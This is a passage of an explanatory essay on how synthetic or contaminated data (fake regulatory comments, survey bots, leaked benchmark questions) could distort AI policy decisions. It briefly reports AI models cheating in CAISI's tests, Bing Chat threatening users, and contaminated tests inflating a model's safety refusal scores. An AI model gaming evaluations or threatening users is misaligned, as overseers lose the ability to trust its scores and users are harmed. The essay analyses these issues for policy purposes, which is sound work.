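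The protection is expensive because most people ignore the invitation. In 2024 Pew Research Center typically reported a cumulative response rate of about 3% for its randomly recruited panel. That rate is the share of people who agree to join, multiplied by the share who stay and the share who answer a particular survey. About nine in ten members invited to a survey answered it, so nearly all the losses occurred earlier. At 3%, a pollster has to start with about 33,000 people to get 1,000 answers.

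Letters, small cash gifts and reminders might, for example, cost $3 per person approached. Recruiting enough people to get 1,000 answers would then cost about $100,000. A pollster that used the same members for 50 surveys would spend $2,000 per survey on recruitment, but a city that wanted only one survey would have to pay the full amount or rent space on someone else's panel. An opt-in sample of 1,000 people at $1.50 each costs $1,500 in rewards.

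A 3% response rate can also bias the results. People who agree to join may trust institutions more than those who throw the letter away, and weighting by age and education will not fully correct this. For some questions, this bias is probably a smaller problem than fake respondents, given how badly opt-in polls overstated Holocaust denial among young Americans.

The South Coast air district could have surveyed 1,000 randomly chosen residents about its rules on gas appliances. If all of them had answered, the margin of error would have been about three percentage points, and the survey would have estimated public opinion much better than 20,000 disputed emails. But many respondents would have been hearing about the rules for the first time. If 5,000 of the district's 17 million people installed gas heaters for a living, a sample of 1,000 would probably have included none of them. The district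 would still have needed public comments to learn how the rules would affect installers' work.

### Sealed and renewed tests

An evaluator can protect a benchmark by keeping the questions secret, running the test itself and publishing only the scores. The test material is then much less likely to reach the training data or the open web. Selecting questions at random cannot protect a benchmark, because a model with a copy of all the questions will be ready for any of them.

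People have to trust the evaluator not to leak the questions or give one company early access, which can be difficult. For example, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI explained in early 2025 that OpenAI owned these problems and could see the questions and solutions for all but 50. Epoch AI kept those 50 back to check OpenAI's results independently. It also acknowledged that it should have been more open about OpenAI's involvement from the start.

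Holding back some problems is useful because a model that has memorised the others should do worse on the hidden ones. But with only 50 hidden problems, the comparison can detect only a large difference. If a model can solve a quarter of such problems, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between its scores on the 50 hidden problems and the other 250. A company's model could therefore gain several points from familiarity with those 250 problems without the comparison revealing it.

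Even a carefully guarded test becomes less secret when an evaluator uses it. Most leading models run on their developers' computers, so the evaluator has to send the questions to the developer. The developer may promise not to keep them, but outsiders can't easily check. The evaluator could run the model on its own machines, but then the developer has to trust it with the model, one of the developer's most valuable assets. The evaluator could also use each question only once, but many evaluators can't afford to because expert-written questions are expensive.

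Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to find. OpenAI examined the problems in SWE-bench Pro's public set, along with their hidden tests, and found that about 30% of the problems were probably broken. If only one organisation had been able to see them, the errors might have lasted much longer. An evaluator can reduce this risk by letting a second organisation inspect the test under a confidentiality agreement, and by publishing old questions when it replaces them.

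Regularly replacing a test's questions reduces the need for secrecy, because a leak stops mattering once the questions change. *LiveBrowseComp* used facts from the previous 90 days for this reason. The drawbacks are that new questions are always needed and scores are harder to compare over time. If a score rises from 40% to 50% between two editions, the model may have improved or the new edition may be easier. Running an older, unchanged model on both editions helps distinguish these explanations. If the older model's score rises by 8 points, most of the 10-point gain probably comes from easier questions.

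### Labels and records for public comments

An agency that cannot keep out synthetic comments can record enough about each comment for readers to discount the synthetic ones. ACUS, which advises federal agencies on procedure, took this approach in 2021.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021), an essay by the ACUS attorney Danielle Schulkin, summarises the recommendation. ACUS suggested that agencies use reCAPTCHA and software that groups duplicate comments, and encouraged them to tell the public which kinds of comment would help most. According to GAO, ACUS also advised agencies to post one example of identical comments or report their number, and to flag software-generated comments. Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* reported that ACUS also wanted agencies to welcome a single comment with many signatures.

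The advice on signatures has become more useful as chatbots have made duplicates harder to recognise. A union that files one letter with 5,000 names gives officials one argument to read and a list they can check. They could contact 200 of the people on it to estimate how many had agreed. Officials had no such list for the number that an organisation could type into the regulations.gov form until September 2026.

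ACUS did not decide how valuable mass comments are. Some participants wanted agencies to discourage them because they add work without adding information. Others replied that mass comments help officials gauge public values and predict how many people will comply with a rule. According to The Regulatory Review, some participants saw a use even for bots, which can find broken links and wrong legal citations in a proposed rule. A group of campaigners outside the process objected to an earlier draft. In Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, they welcomed its attempt to separate real comments from fake ones but warned that the draft might still portray mass comments as disruptive.

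Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) describes ACUS's return to the subject with a project on how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer comments, including their use of contractors and AI. ACUS asked the public for information on 26 October 2026. The deadline is 28 December, according to the policy-tracking site PRIA's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026). ACUS members are due to consider the project at a meeting in December 2027 or June 2028, so agencies will probably wait at least another year for new advice. ACUS recommendations do not bind agencies.

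### GAO's recommendation and the Treasury's objection

In July 2026 GAO recommended that the IRS set policies for identifying, documenting and handling mass comments, including those written with AI. The IRS has no numerical threshold for what counts as a mass campaign. It owns software that can find near-duplicates but has used it on only about five proposed regulations, partly because uploading the comments and setting up accounts can take longer than sorting them by hand.

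The Treasury, which oversees the IRS, disagreed with the recommendation. It said its guidelines already reflected long experience with mass comments and were deliberately flexible. GAO replied that the IRS's manual contains no specific guidance on the subject.

The Treasury has a reasonable case against detailed rules, since the agency's legal duties do not depend on the number of comments and AI tools change quickly. The IRS also coped with two large recent dockets, but it had enough staff at the time. An unwritten practice is hard to follow after experienced staff leave. A short policy could require officials to record how they grouped comments and what they left out, without dictating which software they use. All six recommendations in GAO's report were still open when GAO published it.

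### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 13 July 2026 by Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, would make some of these practices compulsory. The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643, 2026) would require agencies to verify, "to the greatest extent possible", that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments where they could identify them, and adopt a public policy on mass and computer-generated comments within a year. The White House budget office would have 240 days to issue guidance. GAO would have two years to report on how common computer-generated comments were, how they affected rules and how common they were likely to be five years later.

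The bill would do more about automatic submission than about false attribution. A lobbyist who typed a stranger's name into the form would pass the check, because a human had submitted the comment. An association that used a program to upload its members' letters might not pass, even if every member had agreed.

The bill's definition of a computer-generated comment is also broader than the one ACUS used in 2021. Under the bill, a comment is computer-generated only if software primarily generated its "substance". Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for arguments against a rule, picks the best and sends them herself. Her comment might meet the bill's definition, but it would not meet ACUS's, because she took part in sending it. If she had supplied the arguments and the chatbot had only polished them, her comment would meet neither definition. An official who sees only the finished comment cannot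 tell these cases apart.

As introduced, H.R. 9643 would have let agencies post one sample of a mass comment along with the number of copies received. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), which committee chairman James Comer offered at the July meeting, removed that option. Posting one sample makes a docket much easier to read, but outsiders have to trust the agency's number. If every copy is public, a researcher can count them and contact the people named.

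On 22 July the House Oversight Committee approved an amended bill by 24 votes to 19. Higgins said he had changed the text to meet the minority's concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill", according to the committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). But the vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour and Democrats against, according to Legis1. The committee vote is the latest action listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), and there is no sign that the full House has voted since. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

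An earlier version got further, passing the House on 6 May 2024 and reaching the Senate's calendar that December, but it never passed the Senate, according to The Lobby's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024).

A law could cover agencies that further repairs to regulations.gov would not reach. Marcum and Paine point out that 129 agencies do not take part in that site, and that some, including the Federal Communications Commission, run their own comment systems. The largest known fraud happened on one of these systems. The bill would require agencies to update their own websites as well as the shared one.

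### Setting the count aside

An agency could also stop publishing the total number of comments and report only the arguments it received and its answers to them. The law already allows this, and it would remove the reward for submitting the same comment many times. Similarly, a hiring committee can read three of an applicant's papers instead of checking her h-index, and a software manager can check whether new features work instead of counting tokens.

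At two minutes each, reading the 164,654 posted comments on the White House grants rule would take about 5,500 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work. Agencies have started to use AI for part of this work. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments. Agencies must be able to explain their reasoning in court, which is difficult if nobody knows why the software classified a comment as it did. Officials can reduce this risk by using the software to sort comments and reading the important ones themselves.

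Dropping the count would also encourage campaigns to send many different arguments instead of many copies. A chatbot can write a thousand different objections to a rule, and an official has to read each one before dismissing it.

The largest drawback is losing information about how many people care. Suppose a rule would close a benefits office, and 30,000 people write to say that they depend on it. Most make the same argument, so a report that lists each argument once would give them no more space than a single letter. The number matters because closing an office that 30,000 people need does more harm than closing one that 30 need. Nina Mendelson, who has long defended mass comments, writes in an essay reprinted by the Center for Progressive Reform that such comments show the public's "hunger to participate in government". An agency that ignored the total would need another way to learn how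 many people the closure would hurt, such as the office's records or a survey of its users.

| Option | What it restores | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | A link between each unit and a person | People lend their identity to software | Excludes some people, including those who need anonymity |
| Random sample | Resemblance to the population | Members let AI answer, or few people respond | Expensive recruitment, and small groups disappear |
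| Sealed or renewed test | Questions the model has not seen | Leaks and undetected faulty questions | Trust in the evaluator, or a constant supply of new questions |
| Labels and records | The ability to discount doubtful units | Reworded copies escape the label | Staff time and some wrong labels |
| No reliance on the count | Attention to arguments or results | Floods of different arguments | Loses the number of people who care |

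The decision margin can help an institution choose how much to protect a measurement. ChatGPT's margin under the Digital Services Act is more than 70%, so verifying its users' identities would greatly reduce their privacy and almost certainly not change the decision. Roblox's margin is only 3%, but the European Commission could have an auditor examine how the company removes bots and duplicate accounts. This would cost far less than checking 46.6 million identities, and children would not have to show passports.

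## Whether contaminated measurements mislead AI policy

Protecting a measurement is worth the cost only if a false number would lead to a worse decision. The argument that contaminated numbers mislead AI policy has five premises:

1. Decisions about AI depend on the number.
2. A material share of the units behind it is synthetic or otherwise contaminated.
3. The contamination pushes the number in one direction.
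4. The push is larger than the decision margin.
5. The institution cannot correct the error in time.

All five premises have to be true of the same measurement. Proving that a docket contained fake comments and that regulators use benchmarks does not show that anyone misled a regulator. If each premise independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 17%.

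In the table, "strong" means the premise has direct evidence from AI policy or a close equivalent, and "weak" means the evidence is indirect or mixed. "Missing" means no one appears to have published a measurement.

| Measurement | 1. Decisions depend on it | 2. Material contamination | 3. One direction | 4. Larger than the margin | 5. Too late to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public comments | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |
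| Surveys | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| User counts | Strong | Missing | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Citation counts | Weak | Missing | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Voted leaderboards | Weak | Missing | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Benchmarks | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |

Comments get a weak rating for direction because the fakes in the 2017 net neutrality docket supported both sides, while user counts get a strong rating because false users can only raise a total. Every rating in the fourth column is weak because contamination has mostly been too small, or too poorly measured, to overturn a particular decision. The most likely exceptions are close contests, such as the one for first place on Arena.

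### How institutions use the numbers

The first premise is best supported for benchmarks. The European Union requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test and evaluate those models. The final Code of Practice, which describes one way to comply, came out on 10 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission was due to gain the power to demand access to models or order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

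*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that regulation in the EU, government testing in the UK and a 2023 US executive order (since revoked) all relied to some degree on benchmarks being valid. It warns that a system could win approval with a good score but have abilities and risks that differ from those the score implied. The warning is reasonable, but the EU does not approve general-purpose models by their scores. Annex XIII lists benchmarks among several criteria and sets no pass mark, so one false score would not settle a classification.

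Companies connect scores to decisions more directly. Alongside its audit of SWE-bench Pro, a test of ordinary programming, OpenAI says its evaluations inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It also says that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI does not report that a bad score led it to release an unsafe model.

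Public bodies are still developing their methods for testing AI. In early 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, sought comments on a draft guide to benchmark testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says consistent practices for valid evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". CAISI has caught models cheating in its own tests, and NIST advises other evaluators to review the records of each run. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), another guide for evaluators, does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow it and still not know how high a score should be before a government acts.

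Surveys and consultations are less closely tied to decisions. More than 9,000 individuals wrote to the White House about its AI Action Plan but did not get copyright included. Officials also use research, and a study that Tran and colleagues cite found that the rate at which AI policy documents cite preprints rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. But relying on a paper's findings does not mean relying on its citation count.

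Public opinion can also influence AI policy without a poll. Deseret News (2026) reports that an outcry over a proposed data centre in Utah contributed to the downfall of the state senate's president, Stuart Adams, in June 2026. Politicians elsewhere could learn from that result even if every survey on the subject were worthless.

### Capability scores and safety scores

An inflated score can make a regulator too strict or too lax, depending on what the test measures. Suppose a company must add safeguards to any model that solves at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Its model solves 44% of unfamiliar tasks, but the answers to a fifth of the test have leaked, which raises its success on those tasks by 40 percentage points. The model scores 52% (44 + 0.2 × 40), and the company adds safeguards that the rule was not meant to require.

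Now suppose the model must refuse at least 98% of dangerous requests. Its training included 70% of the requests on the test, and it refuses all of those. It refuses 95% of unfamiliar requests, so it scores 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 95 = 98.5% and passes. Out of 10,000 new dangerous requests, it would comply with about 500, rather than the 150 that would be expected from its score. This error is usually worse than the first, because unnecessary safeguards mainly waste money and time, whereas an unsafe model can help someone cause harm before anyone notices the mistake.

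Officials who rely on an inflated capability score may also trust a model with too much. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), accuracy on law questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by 19.8 percentage points when the questions referred to things indirectly. Indirect wording may make questions harder as well as less familiar, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. Still, a court that chose a legal assistant by its MMLU score could expect too much of it. The paper argues that developers should publish contamination checks alongside their scores.

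High scores on programming or mathematics tests help companies sell a model. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. On a test of dangerous abilities, however, a company may prefer a low score, because it can then avoid adding extra safeguards.

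A score can be too low because the tester failed to get the model's best work, a problem known as under-elicitation. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to minimise this, for instance by giving the model tools, more computing time or extra training. If leaked answers add eight points to a hacking score and poor elicitation removes eight, the errors cancel and the score is right by luck. Fixing only the leaks would then make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

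### Whether corrections arrive in time

The fifth premise depends on how quickly someone finds the error and how quickly the decision takes effect. New York's Attorney General published the findings on the 2017 net neutrality comments in 2021, long after the repeal. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after about five months.

Five months is quick compared with most regulation. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the example of a US air quality standard for which changing one number took three years and meant processing 700,000 comments. An agency working at that pace would have time to discover a faulty benchmark, but a company that decides within weeks whether to release a model might not. If the company publishes the model's weights, it cannot take back downloaded copies.

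Caputo argues that AI could help agencies process comments and help courts and the public examine agencies' reasoning. This would make some errors easier to find. But if AI also shortened rulemaking to a few months, agencies would have less time to find errors before a rule took effect.

Some decisions are easy to reverse. For example, the Commission ended Stripchat's designation under the Digital Services Act. A mistaken designation costs the company money for a while, but the Commission can correct it after a later user count.

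### How much evidence a government should wait for

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI models, and said that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". In a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, seventeen researchers wrote that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. The case for this position is that a mistaken ban can do lasting damage, and that predictions about future AI have little past data to support them.

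Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and object to using a lack of evidence as a reason to wait. They value evidence but think the existing supply is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study the effects that are easiest to measure. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. The paper also cites the tobacco industry, which used calls for more research to delay regulation.

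Casper and colleagues' main proposal is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems (such as a ban on a type of model), from process regulation, which limits how they do it (such as a duty to report accidents). Weak evidence can justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to require reports sooner, because the reports supply the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection. By their count, Canada, the UK and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government AI institute, by February 2025.

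The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The 2024 article also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that it did not specify what regulators should do. They also criticise it for leaving out the industry ties of five of its authors. Those ties justify checking the argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

Contamination adds a new argument both for acting early on AI and for waiting for better evidence. Supporters of early action can say that clean evidence may never arrive, because each new benchmark starts to leak once people use it, so waiting benefits companies that would rather have no rules. Those who want to wait can reply that a contaminated score is a poor basis for a ban, which might hit the wrong models and be hard to repeal.

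Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different rules. Requiring developers to publish how they checked for leaked answers is useful even if the score is contaminated, whereas a ban on every model above a certain score depends on the score being accurate. Governments can therefore adopt the publication requirement while they improve the evidence a ban would rely on.

Some process rules are burdensome, however. Casper and colleagues call the harm from accidentally giving some companies extra paperwork "practically negligible", which is plausible for registering a model. The yearly audits under the Digital Services Act are much more demanding, so even a process rule needs a reasonably accurate count of users.

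Calls for better evidence can also be insincere. Tran and colleagues say the relative lack of sources in businesses' comments conflicts with industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking", which may be a delaying tactic. But the number of citations is a rough measure of evidence, because a company could make a good case with one well-chosen source.

### When officials mistake real people for fakes

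Officials who expect fakes may make the opposite mistake and dismiss genuine opposition. In March 2026, for example, 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, in their area, and barely a quarter were in favour, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Gallup dialled telephone numbers at random, so nobody could add fake people to the sample by signing them up. About 46% of the answers would have had to come from false opponents to erase the real opponents' lead.

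In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned for Utah, accused a local nonprofit and a consultancy of working for the Chinese government. Both denied it. The nonprofit's tax documents showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). Deseret News reports that the nonprofits O'Leary accused have since sued him.

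Republican leaders of a House committee then asked the FBI for a briefing, citing evidence that "strongly suggests" foreign influence campaigns, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the opposition to data centers was organic and that there was little evidence of Chinese interference.

OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a small campaign by ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose operators posed as Americans and generated posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that the debate over data centres predated the campaign and that the company saw no signs that the campaign had succeeded.

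In late August, the social media company X said it had found about 200,000 fake accounts, 200 of which had posted about data centres and AI infrastructure. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement from other users, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. OpenAI had seen the campaign use other hashtags too, so his search may have missed some posts.

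Even so, posts that almost nobody read in January are a poor explanation for the later opposition to data centres. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in a survey ending in March to 61% in June and July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said he had restricted construction because of what constituents told him and that China had nothing to do with it.

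The larger of X's two numbers was easy to misuse. Chris Stewart, a former congressman, told Deseret News that the campaign against data centres involved "probably 200,000" accounts, but X had given that figure for the whole network and did not say what the other accounts posted. Stewart also warned against telling communities that none of their concerns were real. A developer who believes that bots are behind the opposition has little reason to answer residents' questions about water and electricity.

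Officials had made a similar mistake before generative AI. In May 2017 the comedian John Oliver urged viewers of his television programme to support net neutrality, and the FCC's comment website slowed down. FCC officials blamed a cyberattack, but the agency's inspector general later found no such attack, Fortune (2018) reported. The inspector general's report, quoted in PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen*, attributed the slowdown to the rush of visitors from Oliver's programme and to design problems on the site.

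Cleaning a dataset can also remove real people's comments. Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020) reported that only 800,000 authentic comments remained in the net neutrality docket after researchers removed the likely fakes, and that the vast majority supported the rules. But by the Attorney General's later figures, roughly 4 million comments were not fake. Most of the difference is probably form letters. According to Fortune (2017), the data scientist Jeff Kao found more than 17 million duplicates or near-duplicates, many of them from legitimate campaigns, while the comments he judged fake varied in wording. Deleting every exact copy would therefore have removed many real people's comments and kept many of the fakes.

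Length is no better as a filter. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 comments on AI dockets because they were under two pages, and individuals had written about 80% of them. That was reasonable for a study of citations, but an agency that ignored the same comments would lose most of what individuals had said. Nina Mendelson and ProMarket (2021) both defend mass comments, ProMarket as data on how people and small businesses expect a policy to affect them.

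People can also dismiss findings about AI models as contaminated. A developer whose model does well on a test of hacking ability might claim that the model had memorised the answers. Sometimes that will be true, but the agents in Anthropic's BrowseComp test solved most of the flagged questions again after the company blocked the leaks. Before dismissing a worrying result, a regulator should ask for a similar rerun on clean or new questions.

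### Insiders, closed tests and company data

An institution that no longer trusts open measurements may turn to sources that outsiders cannot flood. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. It starts with models that interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public safety video. Even if NIST keeps the test data secret, a high score in these areas would reveal little about whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice.

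Replacing an open consultation with a panel of insiders can introduce a larger error than it removes. Suppose 60% of the people who comment on an AI rule oppose it, and someone adds enough fake opposing comments to make up a fifth of the total. The agency counts 68% opposition, 8 points too high. Now suppose the agency instead asks 20 organisations. Fifteen are AI companies that support the rule, and the other five oppose it. The agency finds 25% opposition, 35 points too low. Fake comments would have to make up about 88% of the total to cause an error that large.

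The insiders in this example may all be honest experts, but they differ from the people who commented. Insiders can also rely heavily on their own research. When businesses in Tran and colleagues' study cited research by their own staff, 64% of those citations were preprints, compared with 39% for universities. Preprints can be excellent, but an official who hears only from companies may be relying on work that no independent reviewer has checked. Companies also have other ways to reach officials, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress, so they lose less than individuals do when an agency closes a public consultation.

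Company data create a similar problem. OpenAI and X can see account records that outsiders cannot, so they are best placed to investigate fake activity on their own services. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese data centre propaganda came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building data centres. OpenAI's report is somewhat more credible because the company played down the campaign's effect, even though a larger effect would have helped to discredit its critics. X published no figures on how many people the 200 accounts had reached. Linvill could check only because Clemson had kept its own data on accounts that X later suspended.
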